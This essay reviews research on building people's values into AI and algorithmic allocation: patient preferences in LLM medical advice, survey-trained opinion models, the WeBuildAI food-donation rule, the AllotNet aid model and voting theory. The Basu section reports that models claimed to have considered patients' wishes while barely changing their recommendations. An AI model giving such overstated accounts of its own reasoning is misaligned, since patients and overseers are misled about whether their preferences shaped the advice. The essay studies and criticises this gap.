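Adding a line to a prompt can have a large effect or almost none. Telling models that a comment's reader was a disabled person in India made little difference to their ratings, whereas asking who was most deserving changed how the models in Lukk's study divided money. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether a patient's own words, which are more specific than either of these prompts, change the treatment a model recommends.

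Basu, a doctor, built two cases from notes by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators who serve people on Medicaid. In one, the patient is having chemotherapy but has no primary care. In the other, the patient has chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each responded to both cases 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences.

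| Subject | One wish | The opposite wish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Fewer side effects, since quality of life matters more | As long a life as possible, whatever the side effects |
| Risk | The safest option | More risk for a chance of a better result |
| Cost | A cheaper option where reasonable | The best option at any price |
| Type of treatment | Natural approaches first | Conventional medicine |
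| Who decides | Hear every option, then choose | Be told what to do |
| Effort | A simple plan | A complex plan is fine |

Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. Basu expected the eight wishes about length of life, risk, cost and type of treatment to move the rating in a particular direction. The other four wishes concern how many options the patient hears about or how complicated the plan is.

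| Model | Rating with no stated wish | Average shift over 12 wishes | Wishes that moved the rating the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The largest possible shift is 4 points, so on average the models moved 13% to 27% of that distance. (Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the study's other figures.)

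### Acknowledging a wish and acting on it

All four models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's wish, and three reported that it had influenced every recommendation. DeepSeek, whose ratings changed most, was the only one that ever reported no influence. A model's report that it considered a patient's values therefore doesn't show how much it changed its advice. Basu's instructions also encouraged such reports by telling the models to take stated preferences into account and then asking whether they had.

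Basu treats full acknowledgment combined with small shifts as misalignment. That may be right, but the size of the shift is a poor measure of whether a model acted on a patient's wish. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their ratings could fall by only one point. Their ratings rose by about two points for patients who wanted the longest life or would accept more risk, and moved by half a point or less for patients who wanted the safest option or put quality of life first. GPT-5.2 started higher and moved 1.5 points for the patient who wanted the safest option, which would bring it down to about where Claude and Gemini began. Basu's scoring counts no change as a failure, even when a model already recommends cautious care and has little to change for a cautious patient.

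A better test would have someone other than the model judge whether the final recommendation suits the patient. In this study, the models rated their own recommendations, no doctor checked the ratings, and Basu wrote the patients' wishes. The study used two cases and one answer to each version, and Basu acknowledges that it is a pilot.

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case. With the original prompt, four of the eight wishes moved the rating in the right direction. Five did when GPT-5.2 had to score each treatment against several criteria, and the same number did when it had to state its own default leanings first. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. Adding worked examples, such as less aggressive care for someone who puts quality of life first, still left the number at four.

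None of these differences is statistically significant. The sixth change added a second step in which the model acted as an ethics auditor and reviewed its own recommendation. This had no effect, which is unsurprising because Basu recorded the auditor's suggestions but didn't use them to revise the recommendation.

### Training on survey answers

A prompt can include people's wishes only if they have stated them. An agency planning for thousands of people it has never met has to predict what they want, and models that haven't been trained to do this often predict badly.

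In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models in two stages. They first trained the models on about 44,000 interview exchanges and 411,000 survey records from the US, Europe and China. They then trained them on part of the data from the three surveys used for testing: a Chinese questionnaire about county services and fairness, the China Household Income Project and the US General Social Survey. In the test, the models used details such as a person's age, income and job to predict which answer that person had chosen, so the reference group is the general public.

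The trained models were more accurate than much larger untrained ones. On the American survey, they were right about 51% of the time, compared with 36% for the best untrained model. On the household income survey, they were right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 54%.

Lin and colleagues report especially large gains in predicting the attitudes of rural residents, people aged 76 or over, the self-employed, and people on low and middle incomes. This is encouraging because models often represent these groups poorly, but some of the groups are tiny. Of the 6,043 profiles listed for the questionnaire test, 2,743 are rural and 647 are in the lowest income bracket, while only 12 are aged 76 or over and 10 are self-employed. The gains for rural and poorer people are therefore more believable than those for the very old. The attitudes come from just 161 interviews.

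The researchers also tested models that had skipped the second stage, which gives some idea of how the method would do on an unfamiliar survey. The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right.

| Training | County questionnaire | Household income survey | American survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 52% | 25% |
| Other surveys and interviews only | 36% | 31% | 50% |
| Also part of the same survey | 55% | 67% | 52% |

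Learning from other surveys helped with two of the three and hurt with the third. It didn't help predict how a group's answers divide among the options. On the American survey, Qwen's error on that measure rose from 1.24 to 1.99 after the first stage and fell to 0.18 only after the second. So an agency would apparently have to survey a population before it could train a model to predict that population's answers.

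### Countries and questions left out of training

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on how people in 46 countries had answered 150 questions from the World Values Survey. They then tested the models on countries and questions held back from training, including all eight African countries in the data.

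The model reads a country's name, a question and a list of lettered answers. Before it writes anything, it assigns a probability to each letter, and training pushes these probabilities towards the share of people who chose each answer. The penalty is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the answers, where p is the real share and q the predicted one. If 80% of people say yes and the model predicts 50%, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. If it predicts 70%, the penalty falls to 0.03.

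The table gives results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a scale where 1 means the predicted and real percentages are identical.

| | African countries, familiar questions | Familiar countries, new questions | African countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| After training | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| After training, with the wrong country named | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

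The gains carry over to countries left out of training and, to a lesser extent, to questions left out. The trained model also did better on a separate survey by the Pew Research Center. In Ethiopia, where untrained models had badly misjudged life satisfaction, it predicted the most common answer to questions used in training nearly 80% of the time.

The last row of the table is less encouraging, because Llama kept between three-quarters and nine-tenths of its gain when the researchers replaced the country's name with another chosen at random. Across the seven models, the average share kept ranged from about half to nine-tenths. Most of what Llama had learned was how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. That corrects some bad guesses, but a donor who asks about Kenya wants to know how Kenyans differ from everyone else. All the models still made countries look more alike than they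 are.

These are also averages for whole countries, not for the poor people in them. Cao and colleagues point out that their trained models can only predict survey percentages.

### A food-donation rule built by vote

A third approach uses no language model and builds the decision rule directly from people's choices. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the non-profit when they have surplus food, staff pick an organisation to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. Staff often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer but mean longer drives.

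The researchers recruited 23 participants from the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty, time since the last donation and a few other respects. A program worked out how much weight each person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and those who finished the study chose which version should represent them.

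Ten people chose the program's version and five chose their own. One man kept his own rule even though it predicted 76% of his later choices and the program's version predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. Studies that infer people's priorities from their choices, as most studies of trade-off rates do, would have recorded the priorities he rejected.

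When a donation comes in, each person's rule ranks all the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The table shows an invented vote on organisations A, B and C.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pantry worker | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteer driver | 2 | 0 | 1 |
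| Total with equal votes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with weighted votes | 86 | 70 | 111 |

With equal votes, A gets the food. But nearly all participants in *WeBuildAI* thought some groups' votes should count for more. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The last row multiplies the three voters' points by 46, 24 and 19, and C wins although only the staff member put it first.

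Lee and colleagues tested the finished system on past donations. Compared with the staff's own decisions, it sent more food to organisations with greater need without making the drives longer overall. Few studies in this field build a rule with the people who use a service and then check what the rule does.

However, the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and average household income was $65,700 a year among those who reported it. So the system gives more to needy areas because comparatively well-off people thought it should. Clients might have weighed poverty, distance or regular deliveries differently.

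### A model of aid decisions tested on invented people

AllotNet, Nowak's model for humanitarian aid, is meant to learn from many more people. An online survey in six languages presents 27 dilemmas in which the budget can't cover everyone. Each option has a hidden score on seven ethical criteria. Nowak is keeping the names of the criteria secret until August 2030 so that they don't influence participants.

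The model has eight sets of weights for these criteria, each representing a different moral outlook. It uses facts such as a participant's country, language and decision speed to estimate how far each outlook applies to them. Suppose it estimates that one participant's views are 70% the first outlook and 30% the second, and an option scores 2 under the first and -1 under the second. The option's overall score is 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If the only alternative scores 0.5, the model predicts that the participant will choose the first option about 65% of the time. This example omits a small correction for patterns that the weights miss. Anyone can read the weights to see why one household ranks above another, which is impossible with an ordinary language model.

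AllotNet has passed all 16 of its tests, but these used synthetic participants. Nowak specified a set of moral outlooks, generated 104 million responses from them, and checked whether the model could recover the outlooks from the responses. The model ranked the seven criteria in the right order and sorted the synthetic participants into their moral types fairly well. Such tests are a sensible way to find faults in the software before real data arrive, but they don't show what anyone thinks of aid, and Nowak says they reveal "nothing about human values".

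Real survey answers won't necessarily make AllotNet a model of affected people's priorities either. The survey is open to adults online and, according to its ethics application, recruits no vulnerable populations. Unless many aid recipients happen to take part, AllotNet will learn how other people think aid should be shared.

Who gets help first depends on both the weights and a separate planner, which spends the budget where each dollar meets the most need. A household that is expensive to reach can therefore get help after a less needy one. Nowak worries that a machine will rate the most vulnerable as "not cost-effective", and the planner could bring back part of that problem.

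### When affected people disagree

Every method requires someone to turn conflicting answers into one decision. Suppose an aid agency can hand out food at the market, at the clinic or at people's homes. Eight of ten villagers rank the market first, the clinic second and home delivery last. The other two can't walk far and rank them in the opposite order. Under a Borda count, which gives two points for each first choice and one for each second, the market wins with 16 points, against 10 for the clinic and 4 for home delivery. The two who can't walk far may then go hungry. The rankings don't record that these two would lose their food while the others would lose only some convenience.

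The same thing can happen unnoticed when developers train a model on people's preferences. Nowak cites a proof that if people's answers depend on something the model can't observe, such as whether they can walk, the usual training method combines those answers as a Borda count would. AllotNet therefore has eight sets of weights instead of one, but an agency that uses it must still decide how to combine them.

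No voting rule removes the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the group's choice between A and B shouldn't depend on what people think of C. The Borda count, which in a three-option vote gives two points for each first place and one for each second, violates this condition. If three of five voters rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then B wins by seven points to six. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, although no voter has changed how they rank A and B. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some control over the result.

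When the resource is money, a minority can decide how part of it is spent. In Winterthur, Switzerland, a foundation invites about forty residents, chosen by lot, to distribute roughly 400,000 francs a year to cultural projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) proposes a proportional method for them, in which each voter controls an equal part of a virtual budget and supporters of a project pool their parts to pay for it. In the village, the two people who can't walk far would control a fifth of the money, which might pay for their deliveries. The method doesn't help with things that can't be divided, such as a single kidney or a vacant flat.

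A vote also can't record an objection to the whole list. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the case of software that assigns students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice. Parents can rank the schools on offer, for example, but they can't use the ranking to ask for better ones. The unhoused people who told Kuo and colleagues that housing is a right had a similar complaint. AllotNet's survey lets participants refuse every candidate in some dilemmas, but the agency can't learn from a refusal what they would want instead.

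### What to leave to experts or fixed rules

These problems are one reason to keep some decisions out of any vote. Another is that people's choices can reflect prejudice. Lee and colleagues didn't show participants each recipient organisation's type or location, because these might hint at the race, gender or age of its clients. Nowak's model estimates how much people favour their own group, then leaves that out when it ranks households. Both approaches put equal treatment ahead of what people might have chosen, and a family from an unpopular minority would have good reason to want that protection.

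Experts also know things that are relevant to everyone's priorities, such as which deliveries are likely to fail. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study gave staff the most votes because staff run the operation and understand all of it.

But the people who write such rules make value judgments too. Hiding the type of organisation prevented prejudice, but it also meant that participants couldn't choose to feed people before the animals at a shelter that was one of the recipients. People also define equal treatment differently. In research that Lee and colleagues cite, some groups wanted tasks assigned at random and others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree. Boston commissioned software to set school start times that would reduce racial disparities, but never adopted it because residents objected. According to Lee and colleagues, its designers had overlooked values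 and constraints that mattered to the people affected.

As in medicine, experts are a better source of facts than of priorities. It seems reasonable to set protections against discrimination before anyone votes, provided the people they are meant to protect help write them. A pantry's clients may not know how surplus food reaches them, but someone could explain it in a few minutes and then ask whether a long drive should ever be a reason not to deliver to them.
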